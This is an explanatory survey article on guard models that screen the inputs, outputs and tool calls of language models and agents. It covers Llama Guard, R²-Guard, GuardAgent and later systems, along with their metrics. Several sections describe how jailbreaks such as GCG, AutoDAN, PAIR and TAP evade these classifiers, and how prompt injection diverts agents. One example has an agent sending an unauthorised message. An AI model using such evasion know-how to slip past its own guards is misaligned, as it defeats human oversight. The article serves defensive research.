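# Guard models for AI agents: safety filters that reason and use written knowledge

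## What a guard model does and how it is scored

A guard model, also called a guardrail model or safety classifier, is a separate model that checks what an AI system receives, produces or is about to do, and can block it. According to the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, its one job is to decide whether a piece of content is safe and, if it is not, name the policy it breaks. Developers can also train the main model to refuse harmful requests, but Kang and Li (2024) point out in *R²-Guard* that such training takes a great deal of computing power and human labour, and acts only on the model's outputs. A guard is easier to add and can also check inputs.

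The system a guard checks is usually a large language model, which has learned from large amounts of text to generate, translate or summarise it. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as a browser, a database or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines agents partly as working "with little to no human oversight", which is much of the reason for putting a guard on them. A tool call is an action the agent asks to perform, such as running a command or sending a request. A trajectory is the record of what the agent observed and did during a task. A policy is a set of written rules on what the system may and may not do, and a verdict is the guard's decision (safe or unsafe, allow or block).

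Guards also have to cope with people who try to get around them. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model or its guard allow something it should refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from the user's task. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), this attack exploits the way applications combine untrusted input with instructions from a trusted party such as the developer. The model receives both as text, and *CommandSans* (2025), which proposes removing injected instructions from tool results, describes telling instructions from data as a fundamental difficulty for language models.

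Whether a trajectory containing an injection is unsafe depends on how the agent responds. *AgentDoG* (2026), a framework for diagnosing unsafe agent behaviour, gives two examples in which a tool returns a result containing a hidden instruction. A filter that only searched for malicious text would flag both. But one trajectory counts as safe because the agent recognises the instruction and refuses to go on, while the other counts as unsafe because the agent drifts from its goal and sends an unauthorised message to an outside party.

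### Where a guard stands

A developer can place a guard before the input reaches the main model, after the model produces its output, or before each action an agent takes.

An input guard reads the user's prompt. It can stop a jailbreak attempt or an abusive request early, which also saves the cost of running the main model. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Guardrails and human review* describes two ways to run one. In blocking mode, the main model starts only after the guard approves the prompt. In parallel mode, both start together, so the user waits less, but the application may have to discard the main model's work. OpenAI recommends blocking mode when starting the agent is costly or risky.

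An output guard catches harmful answers to requests that look innocent. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a media generator that returns an inappropriate image for a benign prompt. Checking the output adds more delay, since the product may have to hold back the answer until the guard has checked it.

Checking only the user's input and the final output leaves a gap for agents. An agent may make many tool calls between the two, and an output guard runs too late to prevent harm from those calls, such as a deleted database. In OpenAI's framework, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks run only for the agent that gives the final answer. OpenAI therefore tells developers who need a check on every tool call to put it next to the tool that causes the side effect.

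Microsoft's documentation for its Foundry platform describes two action checks. One covers the tool call, meaning the action and data the agent proposes to send. The other covers the tool's response, where an injected instruction would arrive. Microsoft still labels both as previews. An agent's own guardrail fully overrides the underlying model's, so a developer who configures the agent's guardrail only for input and output leaves every tool call unscanned.

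Actions are harder to judge than text. A command that deletes a folder may be routine or disastrous, depending on the folder and what the user asked for. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) argues that an agent's safety depends not only on the content of its responses but also on whether its sequence of actions stays within explicit limits.

### Llama Guard and its successors

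This line of work began with Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023. At the time, developers who wanted to filter a chatbot could use services that moderate online comments, such as Google's Perspective API or OpenAI's moderation service. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) found these a poor fit because none distinguished between a user asking for something harmful and an AI system providing it. Each service also enforced a fixed policy, outsiders could not retrain them, and all ran on small models.

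Inan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, the smallest language model in Meta's Llama 2 family, meaning they trained it further on examples of the task they wanted it to do. They started from 13,997 prompts, generated a response to each with another Llama model, and had Meta's in-house red team (specialists who probe models for weaknesses) label every prompt and response. They used three quarters of the data for training and the rest for testing.

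Llama Guard takes four inputs: an instruction to judge either the user or the AI system, a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, the conversation, and the format for the answer. The six categories are violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. The guard answers "safe" or "unsafe", and if the answer is "unsafe", it adds a line with the numbers of the violated categories. In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard rates the question safe and the chatbot's reply unsafe, under criminal planning.

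Because Llama Guard is a language model, it assigns a probability to each word it might produce next. The probability that its first word is "unsafe" serves as a score for how dangerous the content is. Inan and colleagues also wanted the guard to follow the category list in its prompt instead of a memorised one. In some training examples, they removed the violated category from the list and changed the correct answer to "safe".

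Llama Guard's direct successors kept its design and widened its coverage. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* uses a standard hazard list from the industry body MLCommons and works in eight languages. Like the rest of the family, it still classifies content, which is a poor match for agents. *AgentTrust* (2026) notes that Llama Guard's verdict on a command that erases a whole disk depends on the surrounding text, not on the fact that the command is irreversible.

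Later guards differ more from the original. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) lists several built for agents, including GuardAgent, which turns a user's policy into executable checks, and ShieldAgent, which uses rules it extracts from policy documents. Other guards accept a new policy with each request, and some let the developer switch a reasoning step on or off.

### Counting the errors

A guard can miss a dangerous case or flag a safe one. Suppose an agent proposes 100,000 actions, 1,000 of them dangerous, and the guard sorts them as follows.

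| | Guard flags | Guard allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 dangerous actions | 900 | 100 |
| 99,000 safe actions | 4,950 | 94,050 |

Recall is the share of dangerous cases that the guard catches, which here is 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of safe cases that it wrongly flags, which is 4,950 of 99,000, or 5%. Some evaluations instead give specificity, the share of safe cases that the guard lets through, which here is 95%.

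The guard's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is low despite these respectable figures. Only 900 of its 5,850 alarms, about 15%, concerned a dangerous action. A person reviewing the alarms would see more than five false ones for every real one.

The cause is the base rate, the share of actions that are dangerous. Safe actions outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1, so a 5% false positive rate produces more false alarms than there are dangerous actions to catch. To raise precision to about 65% at the same recall, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.5%. The proportions in the example are invented, but the imbalance is realistic. *CommandSans* describes the traffic of deployed systems as overwhelmingly non-malicious, so a slow or over-sensitive guard mostly hinders people who have done nothing wrong.

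Plain accuracy hides all this. The guard in the example is right about 95% of the time, and a guard that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time. Evaluators therefore often report F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when both of its parts are high. In the example it is 0.26. Since precision depends on the mix of cases, so does F1, and the same guard can look excellent or poor depending on the test set. With recall fixed at 90% and the false positive rate at 5%, the figures move like this:

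| Share of cases that are dangerous | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 0.92 |
| 7% | 58% | 0.70 |
| 1% | 15% | 0.26 |

The middle row matches ToxicChat, a widely used test set of real prompts to a public chatbot, of which about 7% are toxic. A developer who sees a high F1 on a balanced test set should expect far more false alarms per correct alarm when the guard screens an agent's ordinary work.

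If a guard returns a score, the developer must also choose the threshold above which it flags a case. A lower threshold catches more dangerous cases but also flags more safe ones, so the right setting depends on which error does more harm. Artificial Analysis suggests that a consumer chat product can tolerate a few misses to avoid annoying its users, while a clinical tool should accept more false alarms.

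Researchers use the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, to compare guards without choosing a single threshold. They plot precision against recall at every threshold and measure the area under the curve. A perfect guard scores 1. A guard that assigns scores at random gets roughly the share of unsafe cases in the test set, so AUPRC, too, depends on the mix of safe and unsafe cases. AUPRC also requires the guard to output a score, so Inan and colleagues could not compute it for GPT-4 or Microsoft's Azure service, which did not supply probabilities.

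On prompts from Meta's own test set, Llama Guard reached an AUPRC of 0.945, against 0.764 for OpenAI's moderation service. That test favored Llama Guard because its labels followed the same categories as the training data. On OpenAI's own test set, OpenAI's service led narrowly, by 0.856 to 0.847. On ToxicChat, which neither had trained on, Llama Guard led by 0.626 to 0.588. Part of Llama Guard's drop from 0.945 to 0.626 occurred because nearly half the prompts in Meta's data were unsafe, so even random scoring would have done much better there than on ToxicChat.

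None of these measures includes latency, the delay that the guard adds before a response or action goes ahead. A guard delays a chatbot once or twice per exchange, but it delays an agent at every step if it checks every tool call.

### What was wrong with category classifiers

By 2024, researchers had identified three faults in guards that learn a list of categories from labelled examples. Kang and Li list all three: the guards perform poorly on rare categories, are easy to evade, and need retraining whenever someone adds a category. The evidence is stronger for some of these faults than for others.

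Llama Guard's training data held 3,915 prompts about criminal planning but only 166 about weapons and 89 about self-harm. Its test scores do not closely track the number of examples in each category. On prompts, it scored lowest on sexual content (0.692), for which it had 283 examples, and highest on controlled substances (0.944), for which it had 566. It scored 0.842 on self-harm, but only a quarter of the data was set aside for testing, so that score rests on about two dozen prompts. Having few examples plausibly lowers a category's score, but these results are too few to show by how much.

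The evidence that attackers can evade guards is much stronger. Kang and Li took harmful requests from AdvBench and appended a string of characters that an algorithm had optimised, using Llama Guard's own weights, to lower the guard's score. Llama Guard flagged 82.4% of the plain requests but only 36.2% with the string attached. OpenAI's moderation service fell from 64.5% to 6.8% under a different attack, which evolves new jailbreaks from existing ones. AdvBench contains only unsafe requests, so these figures measure only recall, and a guard that flagged everything would score 100%. They still show that an attacker can undo most of a classifier's protection without changing what the request asks for. Kang and Li attribute this weakness to the guards' lack of explicit safety knowledge.

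The criticism that new categories require retraining applies more to older moderation services than to Llama Guard, which reads its categories from the prompt. When Inan and colleagues replaced its categories with OpenAI's, without further training, its AUPRC on OpenAI's test set rose from 0.837 to 0.847. Adding descriptions and two to four examples per category raised it to 0.872, above OpenAI's own service. But the gains were small, and much of the new list (hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm) overlapped with Llama Guard's original categories. A company's rules on customer refunds or database access would be a much harder test.

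Researchers have tried two remedies. One is to add explicit knowledge in the form of rules, policy documents or stored examples that the guard consults. These sit outside its weights, so a developer can change the guard's behaviour by editing them. Kang and Li, for example, combined classifier scores with written logical rules. The other remedy is to have the guard reason through intermediate steps before it gives its verdict, which could help when a request's harm lies more in its purpose than in its wording.

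A guard can use either remedy without the other. A program that compares each tool call with a list of forbidden commands uses explicit knowledge without reasoning, while NVIDIA's Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B can reason at length when given little more than a list of category names. Many systems use both, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes a written policy and reasons about whether a message violates it. Someone has to write explicit rules precisely, which becomes more of a burden as agents take on more open-ended work, according to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*. Reasoning takes time, because the guard has to generate its intermediate steps while the user or the agent waits.

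## 2024: Joining classifier scores to written safety rules

Kang and Li released R²-Guard in July 2024. It adds a second stage to existing classifiers such as Llama Guard without changing them. The classifiers estimate how likely a text is to fall into each harm category. The second stage uses written rules to combine these estimates into one probability that the text is unsafe, and the guard flags the text if that probability passes a threshold. Kang and Li call this calculation reasoning, but it does not involve a language model writing out intermediate steps, which is how the reasoning guards of later years work.

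The second stage is meant for texts that look slightly worrying in several ways at once. Kang and Li give the example of a woman who gets drunk, finds herself naked in bed with a man, and now wants to hurt herself to numb the emotional pain. The classifiers score the text between 0.32 and 0.45 on the individual categories and 0.48 on "unsafe" overall. All of these scores fall below a threshold of 0.5, so the text would pass. After applying the rules, R²-Guard puts the probability that the text is unsafe at 0.63.

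### The rules and the calculation

R²-Guard has two kinds of rules. A direct rule links a category to the final verdict, as in "self-harm implies unsafe". An indirect rule links one category to another, as in "intent to self-harm implies self-harm". The conference version of *R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2025) lists 35 direct rules and 17 indirect ones. The direct rules cover every category from four classifiers, which are OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard, Google's Perspective and NVIDIA's Aegis. Each indirect rule links categories of the same classifier, so none connects OpenAI's self-harm category to Llama Guard's.

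Some of the rules have obvious exceptions. One rule is that if Llama Guard's self-harm category applies, its sexual content category does not, yet the example above involves both. R²-Guard can still use such rules because each has a weight. Breaking a rule makes a situation less probable but not impossible, and a higher weight lowers the probability more.

The model that does this is a Markov logic network, a standard way of combining logical rules with probabilities. It starts by listing every "possible world", meaning every way of assigning true or false to all the categories and to "unsafe". It then gives each world μ a number, the factor, for the text x:

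F(μ | x) = ∏ᵢ [pᵢ μᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − μᵢ)] × exp(Σⱼ wⱼ · 1[μ obeys rule j])

Here pᵢ is the classifiers' score for item i, and μᵢ is 1 if the item is true in that world and 0 if it is false. The first part multiplies together pᵢ for each true item and 1 − pᵢ for each false one, so it measures how well the world fits the scores. The second part adds up the weights wⱼ of all the rules the world obeys and raises e (about 2.718) to that power. The probability that the text is unsafe is the share of the total that belongs to worlds where "unsafe" is true:

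P(unsafe | x) = (sum of F over worlds where "unsafe" is true) ÷ (sum of F over all worlds)

Suppose a text scores 0.7 on "self-harm" and 0.48 on "unsafe", and the only rule is "self-harm implies unsafe", with weight 1. Each label can be true or false, so there are four possible worlds.

| Self-harm | Unsafe | Fit with scores | Rule part | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | 0.3 × 0.52 = 0.156 | 2.718 (obeyed) | 0.424 |
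| false | true | 0.3 × 0.48 = 0.144 | 2.718 (obeyed) | 0.391 |
| true | false | 0.7 × 0.52 = 0.364 | 1 (broken) | 0.364 |
| true | true | 0.7 × 0.48 = 0.336 | 2.718 (obeyed) | 0.913 |

Only the third world breaks the rule, because in it the text concerns self-harm but is safe. The two unsafe worlds add up to 1.304 and all four to 2.092, so the probability of "unsafe" is 1.304 ÷ 2.092, or about 0.62. The rule has raised it from 0.48, the value it would have if the rule's weight were 0. With a very large weight, the third world would add almost nothing to the total, and the probability would approach 0.75.

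Indirect rules link one category to another. Suppose a text scores 0.3 on self-harm, 0.7 on intent to self-harm and, again, 0.48 on "unsafe". With the direct rule alone, the probability of "unsafe" is 0.53. Adding the rule "intent to self-harm implies self-harm", also with weight 1, penalises worlds with the intent but without self-harm. This makes self-harm more probable and raises the probability of "unsafe" to 0.56.

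### Cutting the number of worlds

Each additional category doubles the number of possible worlds, so n true-or-false items give 2ⁿ worlds. The example had two items and four worlds. The conference version has 35 categories plus "unsafe", which would give about 69 billion worlds, far too many to add up for every message.

Kang and Li solve this with a probabilistic circuit, a tree-shaped model that breaks a large calculation into smaller ones. They draw the categories as a graph, with an arrow wherever one category implies another, and use a clustering algorithm to split the graph into groups with few links between them. Categories related to self-harm might form one group and sexual categories another. R²-Guard then runs a small Markov logic network on each group in turn, always including "unsafe", and carries the updated "unsafe" score to the next group. If the 35 categories fell into five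 groups of seven, each group would have 2⁸ = 256 worlds, for a total of 1,280.

With the circuit, the guard ignores interactions between groups, but this did not lower its average AUPRC in the tests, which was 0.869 with both methods. The rule calculation took 0.0062 seconds per text with the circuit, about 6% of the 0.1123 seconds it took with the full network. The system as a whole speeds up much less, because the classifiers use most of the time. R²-Guard took 1.35 seconds per text with the circuit and 1.45 with the full network, compared with 1.34 for Llama Guard alone.

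A developer who needs a faster guard therefore has to choose faster classifiers. In the conference version, Kang and Li built R²-Guard from OpenAI's service and two small models, ToxicChat-T5 and Detoxify. It scored 0.918 on OpenAI's test set and took about 0.4 seconds per text, compared with 0.788 and 1.36 seconds for Llama Guard.

### Setting the weights without labelled text

Kang and Li's main method for choosing the weights, which they call pseudo-learning, uses no real text. A program generates sets of random scores, each with one score between 0 and 1 for every category. It discards any set that contradicts a rule, such as one with more than 0.5 for self-harm instructions but less than 0.5 for self-harm. It labels each remaining set unsafe if at least one score exceeds 0.5, and safe otherwise. Training then adjusts the weights so that R²-Guard's output matches these labels as closely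 as possible.

With simulated data, the developer doesn't have to collect labelled examples, but the data contain nothing about how people write. The labels follow the same simple principle as an ensemble that takes the highest category score. Any other information in the system comes from the rules and the classifiers.

The exact weights matter little. When Kang and Li gave every rule the same weight on OpenAI's test set, AUPRC was 0.854 at weight 0, 0.922 at weight 5 and 0.931 at weight 10, and it stayed close to 0.931 even at weight 1,000. Pseudo-learning reached 0.927, with an average weight of 5.57. A developer could therefore skip pseudo-learning and give every rule the same fairly large weight. Kang and Li also tried learning the weights from labelled text. In 2024 they reported that this did no better than using simulated scores, but in the conference version it improved results further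 on the two data sets with training examples.

### Results on ordinary test sets

Kang and Li compared guards on six test sets, including ToxicChat and one from OpenAI. Two of the others, XSTest and Overkill, contain harmless questions that sound dangerous, which tend to cause false alarms. The most informative comparison is with an ensemble that uses the same classifiers as R²-Guard but takes the highest score, because any difference between the two comes from how they combine the scores.

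| Average AUPRC over six test sets | July 2024 | Conference version, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.772 | 0.772 |
| ToxicChat-T5 | 0.776 | 0.776 |
| Aegis (permissive version) | not tested | 0.831 |
| Ensemble of the same classifiers | 0.816 | 0.833 |
| Logic tensor network | not tested | 0.835 |
| R²-Guard | 0.869 | 0.882 |

The scores rose in the conference version mainly because Kang and Li added Perspective and Aegis to the classifiers. R²-Guard's lead over the ensemble stayed about the same, at 0.053 in 2024 and 0.049 in 2025. The logic tensor network, another way of combining rules with neural networks, approximates "and" by multiplying scores and "or" by adding them. It barely beat the ensemble, so how a guard applies its rules seems to matter as well as having them.

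Most of the gain comes from the indirect rules. With direct rules alone, the average rose from the ensemble's 0.833 to only 0.841. Adding the 17 indirect rules raised it to 0.882. The rules also helped when used with a single classifier, raising OpenAI's service from 0.870 to 0.907. This is good evidence that relationships between categories carry information that taking the highest score discards.

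The comparison with Llama Guard is less informative because the rules account for only a small part of R²-Guard's lead. In the 2024 abstract, Kang and Li report a lead of 30.2% on ToxicChat, where R²-Guard scored 0.909 and Llama Guard 0.698. But one of R²-Guard's components is ToxicChat-T5, a classifier from the team that built that test set, and it scored 0.885 on its own.

Kang and Li built the sixth test set, TwinSafety, themselves. It consists of pairs of texts with similar wording, one safe and one unsafe. In one pair, both questions are about killing everyone with knives, but the safe one is set in the video game Counter-Strike and the unsafe one in a village. In another, the safe question is about the chemical formula of cocaine and the unsafe one is about where to find the drug. The seven kinds of pairs also cover proverbs, double meanings and bad intentions buried in a harmless passage.

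Half the texts in such pairs are unsafe, so random scoring would give an AUPRC of about 0.5. In 2024, the ensemble reached 0.653, Llama Guard 0.737 and R²-Guard 0.757. R²-Guard rose to 0.780 in the conference version, but Aegis alone reached 0.773, so the rules and extra classifiers together added only 0.007 over the best single guard. Some labels are debatable. TwinSafety labels a sentence about someone killing a bird with a stone for fun as unsafe, although it is a statement rather than a request. Low scores on TwinSafety may partly reflect disagreement over what "unsafe" means.

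### How much the jailbreak results prove

R²-Guard's most striking results came from tests on jailbreaks. Kang and Li applied four attacks to the AdvBench requests. Two were the optimised strings (GCG) and evolved prompts (AutoDAN) mentioned earlier. In the other two, PAIR and TAP, a language model repeatedly rewrites the request, using the target's responses as feedback. The table shows the share of requests that each guard flagged in 2024.

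| Attack | Llama Guard | Ensemble | R²-Guard (circuit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.824 | 0.883 | 1.000 |
| GCG, optimised against Llama Guard | 0.362 | 0.688 | 1.000 |
| GCG, optimised against a copy of R²-Guard | 0.612 | 0.656 | 0.973 |
| AutoDAN | 0.738 | 0.802 | 0.945 |
| PAIR | 0.491 | 0.557 | 0.583 |
| TAP | 0.101 | 0.278 | 0.369 |

The main text of the 2024 paper reports results only for GCG and AutoDAN. Over those attacks, which include three more GCG strings, R²-Guard averaged about 0.99 and Llama Guard 0.62. Kang and Li say R²-Guard is harder to attack because an attacker has to lower the "unsafe" score while keeping all the category scores consistent with the rules.

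That explanation is plausible, but the test cannot confirm it because it measures only recall at a fixed threshold of 0.5. R²-Guard already flagged 100% of the requests before any attack, compared with 88.3% for the ensemble, so R²-Guard's scores may be higher in general. If so, an attack has to lower them more to get a request through, regardless of what the rules contribute.

The formula gives a reason to suspect this. With direct rules only, it simplifies to

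odds of unsafe = starting odds × ∏ᵢ 1 ÷ [1 − pᵢ(1 − e^(−wᵢ))]

Every multiplier is at least 1, so a direct rule with a positive weight can never lower the result, and many small scores can add up. For example, a harmless text might start at 0.20 on "unsafe" and score 0.05 in each of 35 categories. With every weight at the learned average of 5.57, its unsafe probability rises to about 0.60, above the threshold, even though every score was low. The calculation also treats the scores as independent evidence, although three of the four classifiers in the rule list score violence and all but Perspective score self-harm. Real classifiers may give harmless texts much lower scores, and the indirect rules would change the exact figure. The test includes no safe prompts, so it cannot show whether harmless texts are flagged this way.

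The ordinary test sets provide some reassurance. R²-Guard had an AUPRC of 0.882 on XSTest in 2024, against 0.810 for the ensemble, so it was better at ranking harmful questions above harmless ones that sound similar. But AUPRC depends only on that ranking, and would not change if all the scores shifted upwards together. To test robustness properly, Kang and Li would have had to set each guard's threshold so that all of them wrongly flagged the same share of safe prompts, and then compare detection. They would also have needed to attach the attack strings to safe prompts, to see whether R²-Guard was detecting the harmful request or only the odd characters. *SoK*, a 2025 survey of jailbreak guardrails by Wang, Ji and colleagues, found that evaluations often overlook false alarms and computing costs.

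The attack aimed at R²-Guard itself was also fairly weak. GCG needs access to a model's internal calculations, and this access is incomplete for R²-Guard because some of its classifiers run on other companies' servers. Kang and Li therefore trained a small model, Gemma-2B, to imitate R²-Guard's scores and optimised the attack string against this copy, though a string that fools the copy may not fool R²-Guard. The 0.973 in the table shows that this string worked poorly against R²-Guard, and a stronger attack on the real system could have lowered the figure by an unknown amount.

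PAIR and TAP, whose results appear only in the appendix, reduced detection much more than GCG did. GCG adds text to the harmful request but leaves it readable, while PAIR and TAP rewrite it. If every classifier scores the new wording as harmless, the rules have no evidence of harm to use. On PAIR, R²-Guard's lead over the ensemble shrank to less than three percentage points. Kang and Li respond that the rewriting sometimes removes the harm, for instance by turning a gun into a water gun, and that letting such requests through is correct. They do not report how often this happened, so the true detection rate is unclear.

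The conference version did not resolve these problems. Its jailbreak figures for R²-Guard match those of 2024 to three decimal places, although Kang and Li had since added two classifiers, so the figures probably still describe the older system. In the new entries for Aegis and the logic tensor network, both detect far more PAIR prompts than R²-Guard, scoring 0.833 and 0.848. Each score equals that guard's average over the other attacks, so both may be copying mistakes. If they are correct, they contradict Kang and Li's statement that R²-Guard detects far more than the other guards under PAIR and TAP.

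### Adding a category by editing rules

R²-Guard was also designed to make new categories easy to add. Kang and Li tested this on hate, sexual content, harassment and violence. They started with a classifier for one category and added the others one at a time, each with its rules, without retraining the rest of the system. After each step they measured AUPRC on texts from all four categories. The guard did well on every category whose classifier they had already added.

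This is convenient but limited. Editing the rules sets how a new category affects the verdict, but someone still has to supply a classifier that recognises the category in a text. The test needed no new classifiers because OpenAI's moderation service already scores all four of the categories used. A company that wanted to forbid certain refunds would first have to train or find a classifier for them.

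Kang and Li argue that completely unforeseen categories are rare, since laws and company policies spell out what is unsafe. To catch texts in unforeseen categories, they suggest, but have not tested, comparing each new text with typical examples of each known category and sending it to a person if it resembles none of them. They also acknowledge that people must write the rules by hand and that the rules cannot express the order of events. The second limit is serious for agents, because sending an email may be harmless unless the agent has just read a confidential file. ShieldAgent later adapted the weighted-rule method to agents' actions.

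### Later filters built on written knowledge

Others have since tried different forms of explicit knowledge. *KG-DF* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a knowledge graph, a store of short facts that each link two things by a relation. To build it, GPT-3.5 wrote sentences about 16 areas of harm, such as fraud and child abuse, and 15 areas of general knowledge. It then broke the sentences down into facts, for example that hacking a company network is a crime.

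When a user sends a prompt, GPT-3.5 extracts the key terms, and a search finds the closest facts in the graph. KG-DF adds these facts to the prompt as a warning and asks the protected model to decide whether to answer. Because the protected model makes the final decision, KG-DF is not a guard model in the strict sense. Like R²-Guard, though, it relies on knowledge that a developer can edit.

On the open model Vicuna-7B, KG-DF reduced the success rate of PAIR attacks from 88% to 6%. On GPT-4, the rate fell from 34% to zero. Unlike Kang and Li's jailbreak test, this evaluation also measured false alarms, which ranged from 3% to 8% on XSTest depending on the model. However, KG-DF was slower than simply reminding the model to behave safely, taking 7.1 seconds per prompt compared with 2.5.

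It is less clear how much of this success comes from the knowledge. In a separate comparison, Liu and colleagues found that attacks still succeeded 13% of the time when they only placed the retrieved facts before the prompt. The rate fell to zero when they also told the model to judge the request against the warning before answering. They did not test that instruction without the facts. The closest test was the simple safety reminder, which cut PAIR's success rate on Vicuna-7B to 18%, so much of the reduction may come from telling the model to stop and judge the request.

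*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) stores knowledge about attacks rather than about harm. Its three collections contain known jailbreak prompts, attack strategies summarised from research papers, and typical responses from jailbroken models. A language model compares each new prompt and response with these collections. If the input check misses an attack but the output check catches it, the system saves the prompt for future use. When the system started with empty collections, its detection rate rose from 3% to 80% of attacks after about 90 harmful prompts.

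With full collections, GuardrailAgent caught 93.9% of attacks on one older model, compared with 72.0% for Llama Guard 4. It wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, while Llama Guard 4 flagged 0.1%. GuardrailAgent caught every attack that relied on a fixed template, because new examples resemble the stored ones. PAIR attacks were again among the hardest to detect, with detection rates between 70% and 77%. Chang and colleagues attribute this to PAIR's repeated rewriting, which produces more varied wording. The input check alone took 6.8 seconds on average, most of it spent waiting for a remote model to respond.

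The system most similar to R²-Guard is *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which replaces the separate classifiers with one language model. The model estimates the probability of statements such as "the response gives steps for wrongdoing". A program in ProbLog, a language for rules with probabilities, then works out what these estimates imply under the policy. A developer can therefore add a new category by describing it in a sentence, without training a classifier. Chatterji and colleagues also chose to have PL-Guard act on the single strongest rule because this avoids the accumulation of small scores described above.

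PL-Guard was tested on XSTest's 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts. The unprotected model gave harmful help on 22.0% of the unsafe prompts, and PL-Guard reduced this to 0.5%. A simpler set-up, in which the same language model judged the response against the written policy, reduced it to 6.0%. But PL-Guard led to refusals or needlessly limited answers on 14.4% of the safe prompts, compared with 5.2% for the simpler judge. PL-Guard therefore prevented 11 more harmful answers than the simpler judge but caused 23 more bad responses to safe prompts. Both methods took about half a minute per prompt.

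PL-Guard's rules can miss a harmful prompt when the language model's estimates are wrong. One prompt, which XSTest labels unsafe, asked how to obtain another person's official record. The language model put the probability that the request was harmful at only 0.06, and from that estimate the rules correctly concluded that nothing was wrong. Because PL-Guard keeps every intermediate number, a developer can trace the error to that estimate and add a statement about other people's records. *ConceptGuard* (2025) instead takes its estimates from the protected model's internal activity, which requires access to the model's inner workings. It blocks a prompt when certain combinations of features are active.

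Nobody appears to have published a new test of R²-Guard against current attacks. KG-DF, GuardrailAgent and PL-Guard leave it out of their comparisons, and PL-Guard's evaluation includes no jailbreaks. Even the newer tests rely mostly on attacks from 2023 and on models that were already old, such as Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5.

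## 2024 to 2026: Checking an agent's actions against written rules

R²-Guard's rules link categories of harmful text. People who run agents usually need a different sort of rule, such as which hospital staff may read which patient records. A request that breaks such a rule can look harmless, because whether it is allowed depends on who is asking and which data the agent would open. Xiang, Zheng and colleagues released a guard that checks an agent's actions against such rules in June 2024, and their paper, *GuardAgent*, describes it as the first.

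### GuardAgent: turning a rule into code

GuardAgent runs on a general-purpose language model such as GPT-4 and needs no training of its own. The operator supplies the rules in plain language and a description of the agent to protect. For each request, GuardAgent also receives the user's input and the agent's log, which records its reasoning and the action it proposes. It then takes four steps:

1. It searches its memory for the past cases whose text most resembles the current one.
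2. Using those cases as examples, the model writes a plan that sets out which rules apply, what this user may do and what the agent is about to do.
3. The model turns the plan into a short Python program, calling functions from a toolbox that the operator can extend.
4. A computer runs the program, which outputs the verdict and the reason for any refusal.

Xiang and colleagues illustrate this with EHRAgent, an agent that answers questions about intensive-care patients by writing code to search ten databases. Suppose a general administrator asks for a patient's lab results. GuardAgent's plan identifies the user's role, copies out the databases and columns open to that role, and lists those that EHRAgent's code would read. The program then compares the two lists and denies access if the code would read any database or column that isn't permitted. General administrators have no access to the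 lab database, so GuardAgent refuses the request and names that database as the reason.

Xiang and colleagues built two tests. EICU-AC has 316 hospital questions, each from a physician, a nurse or an administrator, and the guard should refuse 162 of them. ChatGPT generated the lists of what each role may access, and clinicians checked them. Mind2Web-SC has 200 tasks for a web-browsing agent, half of which break one of six rules, such as no car rental without a driving licence and no hotel booking for users under 18. The table shows results with GPT-4, except for Llama Guard 3, which is itself a model.

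| | Hospital accuracy | Hospital recall | Web accuracy | Web recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardAgent | 98.7% | 97.5% | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 as guard, without code | 97.5% | 100% | 82.5% | 65.0% |
| Rules in the agent's own prompt | 81.0% | 90.7% | 77.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.3% | 3.1% | 51.0% | 2.0% |

On the hospital test, GuardAgent made only four fewer errors than GPT-4 without code. GPT-4 without code caught every forbidden request but wrongly refused eight permitted ones, while GuardAgent missed four forbidden requests and wrongly refused none. The two differed much more in their explanations. GuardAgent named all the forbidden data in 97.5% of the cases it should have refused, compared with 67.9% for GPT-4 without code.

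Two cases show how code helped. In one, a nurse asked a question that required both the medication and diagnosis databases. Nurses may not read the diagnosis database, but the guard without code added it to the nurse's permitted list and granted access. A program that compares two fixed lists can't make this mistake. In the other case, two databases had a column with the same name, and administrators could read only one of them. GPT-4 without code failed to tell the columns apart. GuardAgent's program stored each column under its database, so it could not confuse the two.

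Code makes the comparison exact, but the model still has to translate the rule and the request correctly. GuardAgent missed a fifth of the violations on the web test. It did worst on a rule about searching for films, music and videos, where it failed to connect detailed requests to the rule. The operator's rules can also be wrong. In the rule list that Xiang and colleagues published, the requirement for booking a flight is "vaccine == false", next to an error message that unvaccinated users cannot book. A program that followed the requirement literally would turn away only vaccinated travellers. This may be a misprint, since GuardAgent did well on flight bookings, but it has no step that checks the rules themselves.

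The results also support keeping the guard separate from the agent. When Xiang and colleagues wrote the access rules into EHRAgent's own prompt, the agent answered only 3.2% of the permitted questions correctly. It apparently could not follow the rules and do the task at the same time.

### Why Llama Guard failed, and what AGrail added

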